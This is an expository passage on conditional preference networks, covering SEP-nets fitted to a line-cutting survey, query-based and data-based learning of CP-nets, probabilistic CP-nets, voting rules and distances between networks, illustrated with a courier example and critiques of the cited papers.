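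A Scenario-Evaluation-Preference network (SEP-net) divides its features into three non-overlapping sets: scenario (S), evaluation (E) and preference (P). Each set has its own rule about which parents its features can have.

| Kind of feature | Possible parents | What determines its value |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario (S) | none | the situation |
| Evaluation (E) | features in S or E | an evaluation function |
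| Preference (P) | features in S, E or P | a cp-table |

Two complete outcomes are comparable only if they describe the same scenario and both contain the estimates that the evaluation functions give for it. The preference features then rank them as in an ordinary CP-net, so each scenario has its own order. If the graph of preference features is acyclic, a program can find the best outcome by fixing the scenario, computing the estimates and sweeping through the preference features. A network with only preference features is a standard CP-net.

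For the courier, Route, Speed and Parking would remain preference features. Whether the parcel contains urgent medicine and whether the school is open would become scenario features, which need no ranking. Delivery time still wouldn't fit, because it depends on all three preference features, and an evaluation feature can't have a preference feature as a parent. A SEP-net can therefore estimate how urgent a delivery is before the courier chooses a route, but not how long each route would take. This limit would matter in a network for planning, but it doesn't affect the line-cutting study, where the request is part of the scenario and the only preference feature is the verdict on it.

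Awad and colleagues used their significance tests to decide which arrows to draw. In the resulting network, Reason affects every evaluation feature except the benefit to the cutter, although the ratings for the diabetic suggest it affects that too. Location affects the benefit to the cutter, the effect on the last person and the likelihood. The judgment depends on Location and every evaluation feature except the benefit to the cutter.

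### One request at the airport

Suppose Ana is at the airport when someone asks to go ahead because their flight leaves in 20 minutes. To predict her answer with SEP-Table, the simpler of the two versions of the network that the researchers fitted, the scenario features are fixed at "airport" and "flight in 20 minutes", and Ana rates each evaluation feature. For each rating, the network finds which quarter of the scale it falls into and looks up what most people in that quarter said about this request. The boundaries between the quarters come from the article, but Ana's ratings and the majority answers are invented.

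| Evaluation feature | Ana's rating | Quarter | Majority answer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole line | −10 | second | OK |
| First person | −15 | lowest | not OK |
| Person in the middle | −10 | second | OK |
| Last person | −5 | second | OK |
| If everyone did it | −30 | lowest | not OK |
| Likelihood | 40 | second | not OK |

The judgment follows the majority of these six votes. Here the votes are tied, so location decides. Across all six airport requests, about 52% of answers were refusals, so the network ranks "not OK" above "OK" and predicts that Ana will refuse. At the deli, where about 62% of answers were approvals, the same tie would lead it to predict that she would agree. If Ana had given −20 for everyone doing it, her rating would be in the second quarter. If most people in that quarter allowed the request, the vote would be 4 to 2 and the prediction would be "OK".

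The votes all count equally, although the question about everyone cutting in was the best single predictor. Four of the six questions concern the welfare of people in the line, and participants gave similar answers to all four, so the fitted network counts inconvenience to the line several times.

### How well the network predicts

The other version, SEP-SVM, replaces the lookup in quarters with support vector machines, a standard method that learns a boundary between two classes. Awad and colleagues compared both versions with four common machine-learning models. They divided the data into five parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other four. The last three rows of the table are simple guesses, calculated from the published percentages for comparison.

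| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees, each correcting the last) | 78.7% |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 76.5% |
| VORACE (100 neural networks that vote) | 71.7% |
| One support vector machine | 71.2% |
| Guess the majority answer for each reason | about 72% |
| Always guess "OK" | about 58% |
| Guess "OK" unless the person wants the main service | about 56% |

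In the 2025 summary's table, SEP-Table only matches XGBoost, although the abstract claims that the model outperforms standard methods. SEP-Table trains faster, in 22 milliseconds against 109, but this hardly matters for a dataset this small. The researchers left the competing models at their default settings. They also chose the network's arrows using all the data, including the answers later used for testing, so the comparison may slightly favour the SEP-nets.

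A guess that follows the majority judgment for each reason is about 72% accurate without using any information about the individual, so knowing a person's ratings adds about seven percentage points. Two of the standard models did no better than this guess. The result supports a link between people's evaluations and their judgments, but most of the accuracy comes from knowing why someone wants to cut in.

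SEP-Table also makes one kind of error more often than the other. The published precision and recall, two standard measures of error, fit the percentages only if refusals are the positive cases. On that reading, the network predicts approval for about 31% of the answers that were refusals, and refusal for about 14% of those that were approvals. Wrongly predicting approval is probably the worse mistake for a machine that uses such predictions to decide when to break a rule.

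A more basic problem is that the fitted network can't make predictions about a new reason. Awad and colleagues argued against relying on a list of exceptions because they wanted to model how people handle cases they have never seen. But they fit a separate evaluation function for every combination of evaluation feature and reason. SEP-Table therefore amounts to about 600 small majority votes, with no entry for a 26th reason, such as a customer whose parking meter is about to run out. The test held back some of the answers, but never all the answers about a reason.

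More general descriptions of a request might help. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), a study of how well language models account for human moral judgment, describes a related set of scenarios that adds a classroom line. The study had 403 participants. It stresses whether the person cutting in line wants the main service and whether they have already waited and received what they waited for. In one scenario, someone has got an apple and found that it is rotten. Features like these apply to new requests, but the fitted SEP-net doesn't use them.

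The model also needs Ana's own ratings as input. A machine deciding whether to let someone through would have to ask her for them or estimate them itself, and the study doesn't test whether it could.

### Fast rules and slow exceptions

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). In the usual account of moral judgment, people apply simple rules when thinking fast and weigh consequences when thinking slowly. Someone might automatically rule out taking an expensive coat from a shop because stealing is wrong, but compare the effects of two charities before giving money. Awad and colleagues propose that people also use slow thinking to work out when a rule may be broken. In their account, people may consider whether breaking the rule has better consequences, or whether everyone affected could agree to it. To judge whether everyone could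 agree, they may use *universalization*, which means imagining a world where everyone feels free to do the same. The idea resembles Kant's test and belongs to contractualism, the family of theories that derive morality from what people could agree to.

In the SEP-net, an arrow straight from a scenario feature to the judgment represents fast thinking, and a path through the evaluation features represents slow thinking. The researchers cite the effect of location as evidence of fast thinking and the effect of the ratings as evidence of slow thinking. The effect of the ratings makes it unlikely that people apply only a fixed rule, but the evidence about speed is much weaker. People might be stricter at the airport because they stop to think about security or missed flights, which would be slow thinking, and the article includes no response times that could test this.

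The order of the questions made no significant difference for any of the 25 reasons. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already gone through the evaluation when they made their judgments, so asking about it first changed nothing. But the result fits just as well if people judge quickly and then choose ratings that justify the verdict. The test could also have missed real effects, since with about 65 people in each group, a difference of 14 percentage points for the catering order wasn't significant. In addition, the test they name is designed for paired answers, but the two groups consisted of different people.

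The fast and slow modes also have different roles than in an earlier paper from the same circle. Rossi and Loreggia had slow thinking check the ethics of fast thinking, which would otherwise follow intuition and personal preference. On that view, the courier's preference network belongs to the fast mode and the priority network to the slow one. In the line-cutting study, both modes produce moral judgments, and personal wishes like the courier's play no part. Neither division is obviously wrong, but the change suggests that "fast" and "slow" are a loose guide to what a network should contain. SEP-nets don't depend on the psychology, since the distinction between features of the situation and features that people estimate would be useful even if everyone made judgments at the same speed.

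### From what people accept to what a system should do

The study's preprint describes it as a contribution to descriptive ethics, which concerns what people think is right or wrong rather than what is. Such a description is enough for some purposes. For example, a robot that carries trays through a cafeteria could use it to predict when people in line will object. But the researchers also hope that machines will one day override rules as people do, and a machine that acts on people's judgments treats those judgments as a norm.

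For queues, this step is fairly small, because the rule exists for the benefit of the people waiting. If they all agree that a customer may fetch a clean spoon, he seems to wrong no one, and their agreement is part of what makes the act acceptable. But they seldom all agree. At the airport, 41% objected to letting through someone whose flight left in 20 minutes. The CP-net's table turns any majority into the same strict ranking, so it treats 59% the same as 89%. This fits badly with the researchers' emphasis on acceptability as a matter of degree. They suggest using probabilistic CP-nets in later work, which might preserve some of the disagreement.

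Who was asked also matters. The study collected no demographic information and gives only averages for Mechanical Turk workers in general, most of whom were born after 1980. Awad and colleagues mention research showing that cultures differ over what counts as a moral issue.

Even a unanimous verdict would need translating before it could go into a priority network. The SEP-net ranks two verdicts, "OK" and "not OK", but a priority network has to rank two actions, cutting in and waiting. "Not OK" translates easily into

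waiting ≻ cutting in.

"OK" doesn't translate into the reverse, because nobody thinks that the customer who dropped his spoon has a duty to skip the line. He may also wait. In the terms used for legal rules, he has a liberty, and the right entry is a tie:

waiting ≈ cutting in.

Copying the SEP-net's ranking directly into a priority network would turn every permission into an obligation. Suppose people judge that a courier with urgent medicine may use the school street. Representing that permission as a tie between the two roads could produce a contradiction, as with the cats and collars. If people think the courier *should* take the school street, the modeller can avoid the problem by writing a strict preference, but the study's yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish "may" from "should".

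### Rules with higher stakes

Most earlier work in this area studied rare and terrible choices, such as the trolley problem. Awad and colleagues chose queues to study everyday reasoning. They hope their account also covers organisational norms, religious norms and other conventions, but say that finding out will take many more experiments. Each new rule would need its own evaluation features. For sensitive fields such as health care, they call for careful modelling and mention strict constraints that would be set by experts rather than learned from data.

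There are good reasons for such caution. Cutting in line usually delays each person by only a minute or two, and those who wait may later need the same favour. But speeding past a school endangers children, who get little in return and are unlikely to take part in the survey. The harm is also improbable but very large, and asking how much worse off someone would be doesn't separate the size of a harm from its likelihood. In a network fitted like SEP-Table, a child's death would count as one vote among six, so several minor conveniences could outvote it.

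In the study, people may also have agreed less as the stakes rose. Five of the six airport requests divided people almost evenly, with approval between 45% and 59%. Guessing the majority answer correctly predicts about 76% of judgments at the deli and the bathroom, but only 60% at the airport. This evidence is weak because there were only three settings, and the reasons differed in each. If the pattern holds more widely, surveys would give the least guidance about the rules where mistakes are most serious.

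The question of what would happen if everyone did the same is probably the part most worth carrying over, because it makes sense for almost any rule and distinguishes cases that look alike to the person breaking it. If every late courier drove past the school at 50, the street would be dangerous all day, but if only those carrying urgent medicine did so, there might be a few such trips a month. Someone would still have to decide how much danger from those few trips is acceptable, and a SEP-net fitted to opinions about queues contains no information about that.

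## Obtaining the networks from people

Except for the one fitted to the queue survey, the networks so far came from a modeller who already knew what belonged in the tables. Usually somebody has to get that information from people. If the modeller knows which features depend on which, one question per table row is enough. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that the dependencies are generally unknown at the start. Online shops may also describe a product by thousands of features, only a few of which matter to any one customer.

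### Asking for comparisons

Learning theorists distinguish two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether one outcome is better than another. An *equivalence query* asks whether a whole network is right. If it isn't, the person has to name a pair of outcomes that the network ranks wrongly. Koriche and Zanuttini limit membership queries to *swaps*, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature, because people find these easiest to compare.

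*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives a method that uses only membership queries and assumes that no feature has more than one parent. For each yes/no feature, the program asks which value is better, then asks again with every other feature reversed. If the two answers agree, the feature has no parent. If they differ, one of the other features is its parent, and the program finds it by repeatedly halving the list of candidates.

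Suppose a road-safety officer knows the courier's priorities, and the program has only the names and values of the three features. The program asks about each feature twice. The officer answers "ring road" both times for Route and "bay" both times for Parking. For Speed, the officer prefers 30 on the school street with a stop at the door, but 50 on the ring road with a stop in the bay. Either Route or Parking could explain the change, so the program asks about the school street with a stop in the bay. The officer prefers 30, so Route is the parent of Speed. The program has now built the whole priority network from seven questions.

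The method needs at most about 2n + e·log₂n questions, where n is the number of features and e the number of arrows. For 16 features joined in a tree by 15 arrows, that is 92 questions, 60 of them only to find the parents. A modeller who already knew the arrows could fill the tables with 31 questions.

The number of settings to try rises quickly when a feature may have several parents. In Koriche and Zanuttini's example, a household robot has to learn which evening clothes Susan likes. She prefers a red shirt if her jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white one if they aren't. She therefore wants the red shirt whether the jacket and trousers are both black or both white, so the two-question test would not detect that her choice of shirt depends on them. To detect two parents, the program must try settings in which every pair of other features takes all four combinations. With up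 to k parents, the number of settings for each feature grows at least in proportion to 2ᵏ·log₂n. For a fixed k, the bound for Alanazi and colleagues' method grows like n·log n. This still improves on the earlier bound they compare it with, from *Learning Ordinal Preferences on Multiattribute Domains* (Chevaleyre, Koriche and colleagues, 2011), which grows like nᵏ⁺¹.

Blank rows double the number of questions, because a "no" to "is A better than B?" could mean that B is better or that neither is. This matters for legal priorities, where many rows may be blank. A modeller could avoid most of the extra work by offering "neither" as a third answer.

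Equivalence queries help most when few of the features matter. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that a program can identify acyclic networks efficiently with equivalence and membership queries together, but not with equivalence queries alone. Using both takes at most one equivalence query for each row and arrow in the network, plus one more, and about log₂n membership queries for each arrow, where n is the number of features. Susan's network has six rows and two arrows, so 9 equivalence queries and 20 membership queries would be enough even if her wardrobe had 1,000 features. A program that can't use equivalence queries has to ask about all 1,000 features, since any of them might matter.

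It is less clear that a person could answer an equivalence query. Koriche and Zanuttini suggest that a person's behaviour can supply the answers. For example, if the robot lays out an outfit and Susan changes one item, the robot has found a mistake in its network. Alanazi and colleagues, however, think it unreasonable to expect an online shopper to verify a network. As far as they know, equivalence queries have worked in practice only where another program answers them.

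For a small priority network, though, people could look at the full ranking and object. The residents who wanted vans off the ring road might have objected when they saw that the school street at 50 now ranked above the ring road at 50. Their objection would make Speed a parent of Route, which was already a parent of Speed. A network that represents these residents' beliefs therefore has to contain a cycle, so an algorithm that learns only acyclic networks can't find one, however many questions people answer.

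### Wrong and missing answers

The bounds above assume that people always answer, and answer correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also consider a person who sometimes says "I don't know" and one who sometimes gives the wrong answer. They assume that repeating a question word for word gets the same response, so the program changes some of the other features, asks again, and takes the majority answer.

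How well this works depends on how many comparisons there are for each row. With n yes/no features, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ swaps for each row of a feature with k parents. The courier's Parking row has four, but each Speed row has only two. If the officer misjudges both comparisons on the school street, no further questions can recover that row. In a table where every other feature is a parent, one wrong answer makes the row unrecoverable. Dependencies therefore take more questions to find and leave less evidence for checking the answers.

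Majority voting also requires the mistakes to vary between versions of the question. An officer who reads "50" as miles per hour will make the same mistake in every version, so voting won't correct it.

Learning a CP-net is harder when the program has a fixed list of comparisons and can't ask for more. Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) prove in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* that learning from such a list is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. They also give an algorithm that predicts unseen comparisons accurately if the list meets certain conditions. Alanazi and colleagues note that a list consisting only of swaps can be handled efficiently. If the list contains contradictions, no consistent network fits all of it, so the program can only look for one that fits most of it.

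### Learning from what people choose

Businesses record sales but seldom record comparisons. Gimenez and Mengin (2024), in a paper also called *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, learn CP-nets from three sales histories that the car maker Renault supplied. Each history covers 12 months of sales of one model and lists between 14,786 and 27,088 cars, described by 44 to 87 features.

Their method looks for the network that minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the network and one of the sales. The length of a car's description depends mainly on how many of its features differ from the value that the network's tables rank first, given the values of the parent features. A network therefore gives a short description of the sales when popular cars have few such features.

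The courier example shows how this decides whether to draw an arrow. Suppose a depot records 100 deliveries: 60 took the ring road at 50 and used the bay, 30 took the school street at 30 and used the bay, and 10 took the school street at 50 and stopped at the door. Without any arrows, the tables rank the ring road, 50 and the bay first, and the deliveries differ from these choices 80 times in total. With an arrow from Route to Speed, 30 ranks first on the school street, and the total falls to 60. The arrow is worth adding if it takes less space to describe than it saves. Finding the best network is NP-complete even for a simplified version of this score, so the program starts from a simple network and adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time.

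To test the result, Gimenez and Mengin held back a fifth of the cars and revealed their features one by one in random order, using the network to predict each one before revealing it. A single network was right 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the car model. Sorting the cars into three groups and learning a network for each raised this to between 88% and 93%. Bayesian networks, which record probabilities instead of preferences, did better on two of the datasets but were much slower, and on the third they didn't finish within 72 hours. The paper doesn't report how accurate it would be to always predict the most common value of each feature, so it is hard to know how much the network's arrows improve the predictions.

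These networks represent what a population tends to buy. The records contain nothing about the buyers, and Gimenez and Mengin acknowledge that advertising, special offers and unavailable options also affect what people buy. The problem is more serious for a priority network, because the program ranks the most common value first. If most vans stop in the bus lane, for example, it will rank the bus lane above the other places to stop.

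### Letting a language model answer

People often describe what they want in ordinary prose, and a language model might use that description to answer questions about their preferences. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) describes a system for assigning university courses in which students write down what they are looking for and a model compares bundles of courses on their behalf. In experiments with simulated students, the model often made mistakes when it was simply asked for a comparison, especially when the text was long and mentioned many courses. The researchers therefore made it list the relevant preferences before choosing.

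Gaps in a ranking seem to be a further difficulty. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the stated preferences didn't determine which of two bundles was better. The two models tested almost never indicated this, although they answered every matching question in which the preferences did determine the better bundle. Putting the preferences into natural language made no difference. Neither paper extracts a CP-net, but the second result is a reason for caution. A model that filled in a priority network might rank two speeds that the law doesn't rank, leaving no blank row to alert the modeller to the gap.

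### Putting probabilities in the tables

An ordinary CP-net table cannot record that an answer is uncertain or that people disagree. A *probabilistic CP-net*, or PCP-net, gives each row a probability for each possible ranking of the values. Choosing a ranking at random for each row, independently, produces an ordinary CP-net, so a PCP-net describes a collection of CP-nets and how likely each one is. *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items* (Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini, 2014) uses PCP-nets to represent the preferences of a group of users compactly, and the model can later be adjusted to an individual user.

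Suppose a survey about Route and Speed gives these invented figures:

| Row | More common ranking | Probability | Opposite ranking | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | ring road ≻ school street | 0.8 | school street ≻ ring road | 0.2 |
| Speed on the school street | 30 ≻ 50 | 0.9 | 50 ≻ 30 | 0.1 |
| Speed on the ring road | 50 ≻ 30 | 0.7 | 30 ≻ 50 | 0.3 |

The courier's priority network without Parking has all three of the more common rankings, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. The ring road at 50 has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of being the best outcome. The probability is 0.24 for the ring road at 30, 0.18 for the school street at 30, and 0.02 for the school street at 50.

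The probability that one outcome dominates another is the sum of the probabilities of the networks in which it does. The ring road at 50 dominates the school street at 30 if the ring road is the better route and 50 is the better speed on at least one of the two roads, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.584. The school street at 30 dominates with probability 0.186, and the two are incomparable with probability 0.23.

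Treating the rows as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose the 10% who favour 50 past the school all belong to the 20% who favour the school street. The school street at 50 is then the favourite of 10% of people, five times the 2% that the PCP-net predicts.

A probability of 0.9 may mean that nine people in ten hold a view, or that a modeller is 90% sure what one person thinks. In a priority network, the first meaning describes a disagreement about what is right, and asking the same people more questions won't necessarily reduce it.

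If people always choose their favourite outcome, we can work out most of these numbers from their choices. In the example, 80% would take the ring road, and 70% of those would drive at 50. But we can't tell from the choices which way the arrow points. A PCP-net with the arrow from Speed to Route would produce the same choices if 58% of people preferred 50, and 97% of those at 50 and 57% of those at 30 preferred the ring road. Since parents have priority over children, the two versions rank the remaining outcomes differently. According to Gimenez and Mengin, Bigot and colleagues determine the direction by asking people to compare pairs.

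### Voting with several networks

A community that needs one set of priorities can keep everyone's network and count each one as a vote. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004) do this in *mCP nets*, where *m* is the number of people. Each network may leave some features unranked, and one person's ranking may depend on another's choice. In the paper's example, Bob wants cheese if Alice has cheese, and dessert if she has dessert.

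Suppose a teacher, a resident of the flats beside the ring road, and a driver vote on Route and Speed. The teacher's network is the priority network. The resident agrees about speeds but prefers vans to use the school street. The driver prefers the ring road and a speed of 50 on either road. Each person's network determines their vote on each pair of outcomes.

| Pair | Teacher | Resident | Driver | Majority |
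|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring 50 or ring 30 | ring 50 | ring 50 | ring 50 | ring 50 |
| ring 50 or school 30 | ring 50 | school 30 | ring 50 | ring 50 |
| ring 50 or school 50 | ring 50 | school 50 | ring 50 | ring 50 |
| ring 30 or school 30 | ring 30 | school 30 | ring 30 | ring 30 |
| ring 30 or school 50 | ring 30 | school 50 | incomparable | none |
| school 30 or school 50 | school 30 | school 30 | school 50 | school 30 |

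Rossi, Venable and Walsh define five ways of counting such votes. The *Pareto* rule ranks one outcome above another only if nobody objects. Here it ranks only one pair, which rules out only the ring road at 30. The *majority* rule requires more votes in favour than votes against and incomparable votes combined, and under it the ring road at 50 wins. The *max* rule requires only that the votes in favour outnumber the votes against and the incomparable votes separately. With three voters it gives the same result as the majority rule, but with four it would allow a ranking that two support, one opposes and one can't compare. The *lexicographic* rule orders the voters by importance and counts each one's vote only if all the voters before them are indifferent. If the teacher comes first, the others have no influence here.

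Under majority voting, one option may not beat another even when that result seems obvious. In the table, the ring road at 30 beats the school street at 30, which beats the school street at 50, but the ring road at 30 doesn't beat the school street at 50. With more options, majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three people ranked three roads A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by two votes to one. Rossi, Venable and Walsh write that each of their rules always has an optimal outcome, but the majority rule has none in this case.

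The fifth rule, called *rank*, adds up an outcome's ranks across all voters' networks, and the outcome with the lowest total wins. An outcome's rank in a network is the smallest number of flips between it and that network's best outcome. Because the totals are numbers, any two outcomes can be compared.

| Outcome | Teacher | Resident | Driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring 50 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
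| ring 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| school 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| school 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The winner is reasonable, but the rule ranks speeding past the school above passing it at 30, an order that two of the three voters reject. If all three held the teacher's network, the totals would be 3 for the school street at 50 and 6 for the school street at 30, so the rule would rank 50 above 30 even though every voter prefers 30. Rossi, Venable and Walsh claim that the rank rule always respects a unanimous preference, but this example contradicts their claim. Counting the longest chain of worsening flips instead of the shortest would fix this. For the original three voters, the school street at 30 would then come second.

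### Voting one feature at a time

Comparing whole outcomes takes more work as features are added. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) describes Jérôme Lang's proposal to vote on each feature in turn. People vote on a feature only after the group has settled the values of its parents.

The method requires the CP-nets to be *O-legal*, meaning that there is an order O of the features in which no feature depends on a later one in any of the networks. Route followed by Speed is such an order for the teacher, the resident and the driver. The ring road wins the vote on Route by two to one, and all three then choose 50. If a fourth voter preferred the ring road at 50 and the school street at 30, the networks would no longer be O-legal in that order, because this person couldn't vote on the route without knowing the speed. Voting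 on Speed first wouldn't help, since the teacher's preferred speed depends on the route.

Sequential voting finds a single outcome, not a ranking. According to Ali and colleagues, it can also lead to paradoxes, which researchers have shown how to avoid when all the networks have the same graph. Even with a shared graph, the chosen outcome can be nobody's favourite. Suppose nobody's preferences have any dependencies, and the three favourites are the ring road at 50 with the door, the ring road at 30 with the bay, and the school street at 50 with the bay. Majority voting on each feature selects the ring road at 50 with the bay. This seems a fair compromise here, since it differs from each favourite in only one feature.

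### Merging the tables

A priority network has to rank outcomes, so a community may want a single merged network. Ali and colleagues measure how badly a merged network fits by counting the swaps on which it disagrees with each person's network. They then look for the network with the fewest total disagreements, and they can do this separately for each feature's table.

The ideal table follows the majority on every swap, but it can be far more complicated than any individual's table. Suppose three people vote on Speed, with Route and Parking as possible parents. The first wants 30 on the school street and 50 on the ring road. The second wants 30 when the van will stop in the bus lane and 50 otherwise. The third always wants 30. The majority favours 50 only on the ring road with a stop in the bay, so the merged table needs two parents, although no individual table has more than one. Its total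 disagreement is 3. With more people and features, the ideal table can become exponentially larger than the tables it combines.

Ali and colleagues study the shortcut of adopting whichever person's table has the smallest total disagreement with the others. In the example, each of the three tables has a total of 4. Earlier work had shown that the shortcut is never more than twice as bad as the ideal. Ali and colleagues prove that it is at most 4/3 as bad if no individual table has more than one parent, and the example reaches that limit. For the teacher, the resident and the driver, the shortcut gives the teacher's network, which has a disagreement of 3 out of a possible 12, and no other network has less.

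The tables may come from different people, so the merged network can contain a cycle that none of the original networks had. For example, one person's Route table may depend on Speed, while another person's Speed table depends on Route. This can't happen if the original networks are O-legal, because all their arrows follow the same order.

### Learning scores instead

Developers who train language models on annotators' comparisons usually represent values as a *reward function*, which gives each answer a score. A common method adjusts the scores so that the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. This method needs no list of features, and it tolerates contradictory answers, which bring the two scores closer together. An 89% majority corresponds to a gap of about 2.1 and a 59% majority to a gap of about 0.4, so the scores preserve the size of a majority.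 Unlike a CP-net, however, a reward function leaves no pair incomparable and has no rows that people can dispute. It also averages over the annotators without anyone explicitly deciding how to count their votes. A CP-net requires somebody to choose a voting rule, which is more work but lets others criticize the choice.

### How little data there is

Very little real data about people's CP-nets exists. Gimenez and Mengin say that comparisons between pairs are "not commonly stored", and their car sales data includes none. The query-learning results are theorems about idealised respondents, Susan is fictional, and the bounds on merging tables hold whether or not anyone has such preferences. The survey about queues collected real moral judgements, but these were yes-or-no verdicts on requests, from which the researchers later built the network.

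Claims about practice are therefore mostly conjecture. Ali and colleagues cite the argument that people's preferences seldom depend on many features at once, which would make networks with one parent per feature realistic. This may hold for shopping preferences, but legal rules often have several conditions, and the 4/3 guarantee doesn't cover a table with two parents. It is also unknown how often people's answers form cycles, how many pairs they would call incomparable, or whether they would accept the rankings that follow from their own tables.

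A fairly small study could answer some of this. Of the 28 pairs of courier outcomes, 12 are swaps. Researchers could build each participant's network from the 12 swaps, use it to predict the other 16 comparisons, and then ask the participant to make those comparisons. If participants often rejected the predictions, the all-else-equal reasoning itself would be at fault, and better questions would not fix it.

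## Measuring how far the preferences are from the priorities

Once both networks are complete, we can measure how much they differ. Comparing the tables row by row gives only a rough measure, because some rows affect the ranking far more than others. Reversing just the Route row in the residents' network moved the school street at 50 from last place to second. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares the networks' rankings of whole outcomes. The aim is to detect when someone's preferences stray from exogenous priorities, for example when a hiring committee's preferences over candidates conflict with guidelines on diversity.

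*Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets* (Wicker, 2006) proposed a distance between the induced orders of two CP-nets before Loreggia and colleagues did, to help social networking sites match users with similar interests. Wicker's method also handles people whose CP-nets contain different features, which Loreggia and colleagues leave to future work.

### Counting the pairs the networks rank differently

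The Kendall tau distance between two complete rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. Since CP-nets leave some pairs unranked, Loreggia and colleagues add a penalty p for each pair that only one of the networks ranks. The table applies their definition to the courier's 28 pairs, with p = 0.5.

| How the two networks treat a pair | Each pair adds | Courier's pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
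| opposite orders | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| one ranks it, the other doesn't | p | 5 | 2.5 |
| same order | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| neither ranks it | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The distance is 16 + 5p, or 18.5 here.

To make networks of different sizes comparable, Loreggia and colleagues divide by the number of pairs that at least one network ranks. For the courier that number is 23, so the normalized distance is 18.5/23 = 0.804, on a scale from 0 for identical networks to 1 for complete reversal. As p approaches 1, the result rises towards 0.913. (Two later papers from the group divide by the number of outcomes instead. That must be a slip, since it would put the courier at 2.3 on a scale that ends at 1.)

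The penalty can't be lower than 0.5, because a distance has to satisfy the triangle inequality: going from A to C by way of B must never be shorter than going directly. The teacher and the driver from the vote on Route and Speed, joined by a traffic planner, show what goes wrong. The driver always prefers the ring road and 50. The planner also prefers 50, but would send fast vans round the ring road and slow ones past the school. The teacher and the planner both have complete rankings:

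teacher: ring 50 → ring 30 → school 30 → school 50

planner: ring 50 → school 50 → school 30 → ring 30

They put three pairs in opposite order, so their distance is 3. The driver disagrees with each of them about one pair and leaves one pair unranked, so the driver's distance from each is 1 + p. These two distances add up to 2 + 2p, which is less than 3 if p is below 0.5.

Loreggia and colleagues also exclude p = 1 so that each network has exactly one most distant network, the one with every row reversed.

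### Why the exact distance takes so long

With m yes/no features, there are 2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1) pairs of outcomes. That is 28 for the courier, 130,816 for nine features and about 550 billion for twenty. Calculating the distance directly from the definition means checking every pair in both networks, and even a single dominance query can be hard.

Two acyclic CP-nets without unnecessary arrows are at distance zero only if their graphs and tables are identical, as Loreggia and colleagues say in their introduction. An acyclic network's tables directly determine the order of any two outcomes that differ in one feature, so two networks with the same induced order must agree on every row. A program can therefore recognise a distance of zero just by reading the tables. Yet Loreggia and colleagues also offer a proof that no polynomial method can do this unless P = NP. The proof relies on an earlier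 result that it is hard to tell whether two CP-nets induce the same order, but their paper considers only acyclic networks without unnecessary arrows.

The proof therefore doesn't apply to these networks. Computing the exact distance may well still be hard, and elsewhere in the paper Loreggia and colleagues call this a conjecture. A follow-up paper describes the distance as NP-hard without calling this a conjecture.

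### Two approximations

The first approximation, O-CPD, requires the two networks to be O-legal, meaning that a single order of the features is consistent with the dependencies in both. It uses that order to extend each network's partial order to a complete ranking, sorting outcomes by whether they have the preferred value of the first feature, then of the second, and so on. O-CPD is the share of outcome pairs on which the two complete rankings disagree.

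Nobody has to write out the rankings to calculate it. First, the parents of each feature must be the same in both networks, which only takes some copying of rows. The courier prefers 50 on every road, so the Speed table gets two identical rows, one for each road. Then every row on which the networks differ adds

2^(f + (m − 1) − k),

where f is the number of features that come later in the order and k is the number of parents. This counts the pairs of outcomes that fit the row's condition and for which this feature is the first on which they differ. Dividing the sum by the total number of pairs gives O-CPD.

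The second approximation, I-CPD, needs no shared order of features. Each differing row adds

2^(m − 1 − k + c),

where c is the number of features that depend on this one once the parents match. This counts pairs that fit the row's condition, differ in the feature, and otherwise differ at most in its children. In the courier's case, the order for O-CPD is Route, Speed, Parking.

| Differing row | O-CPD | I-CPD |
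|---|---|---|
| Route | 2^(2 + 2 − 0) = 16 | 2^(2 − 0 + 1) = 8 |
| Speed on the school street | 2^(1 + 2 − 1) = 4 | 2^(2 − 1 + 0) = 2 |
| Parking | 2^(0 + 2 − 0) = 4 | 2^(2 − 0 + 0) = 4 |
| Sum | 24 | 14 |
| Maximum | 28 | 16 |
| Distance | 0.857 | 0.875 |

The maximum of 16 for I-CPD comes from correcting the published formula, which adds one term per feature instead of one per row. Speed has two rows, so the published formula gives a maximum of 14 and a distance of 14/14 = 1, even though the networks agree about the ring road. It would also put the distance between the priority network and its complete reversal at 16/14, which is above the limit of 1.

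Even with this correction, I-CPD isn't a true distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Loreggia and colleagues state that it is a distance, but leave out the proof for lack of space. The teacher, the driver and the planner are a counterexample. I-CPD puts the driver at 1/6 from each of the others, but puts the teacher and the planner at 1/2 from each other, which is more than the 1/3 obtained by going through the driver. This happens because the teacher's Speed depends on Route and the planner's Route depends on Speed. When these two are compared, matching the parents gives both features a child, which doubles the weight of their rows. The exact distances, with p = 0.5, are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which satisfy the inequality.

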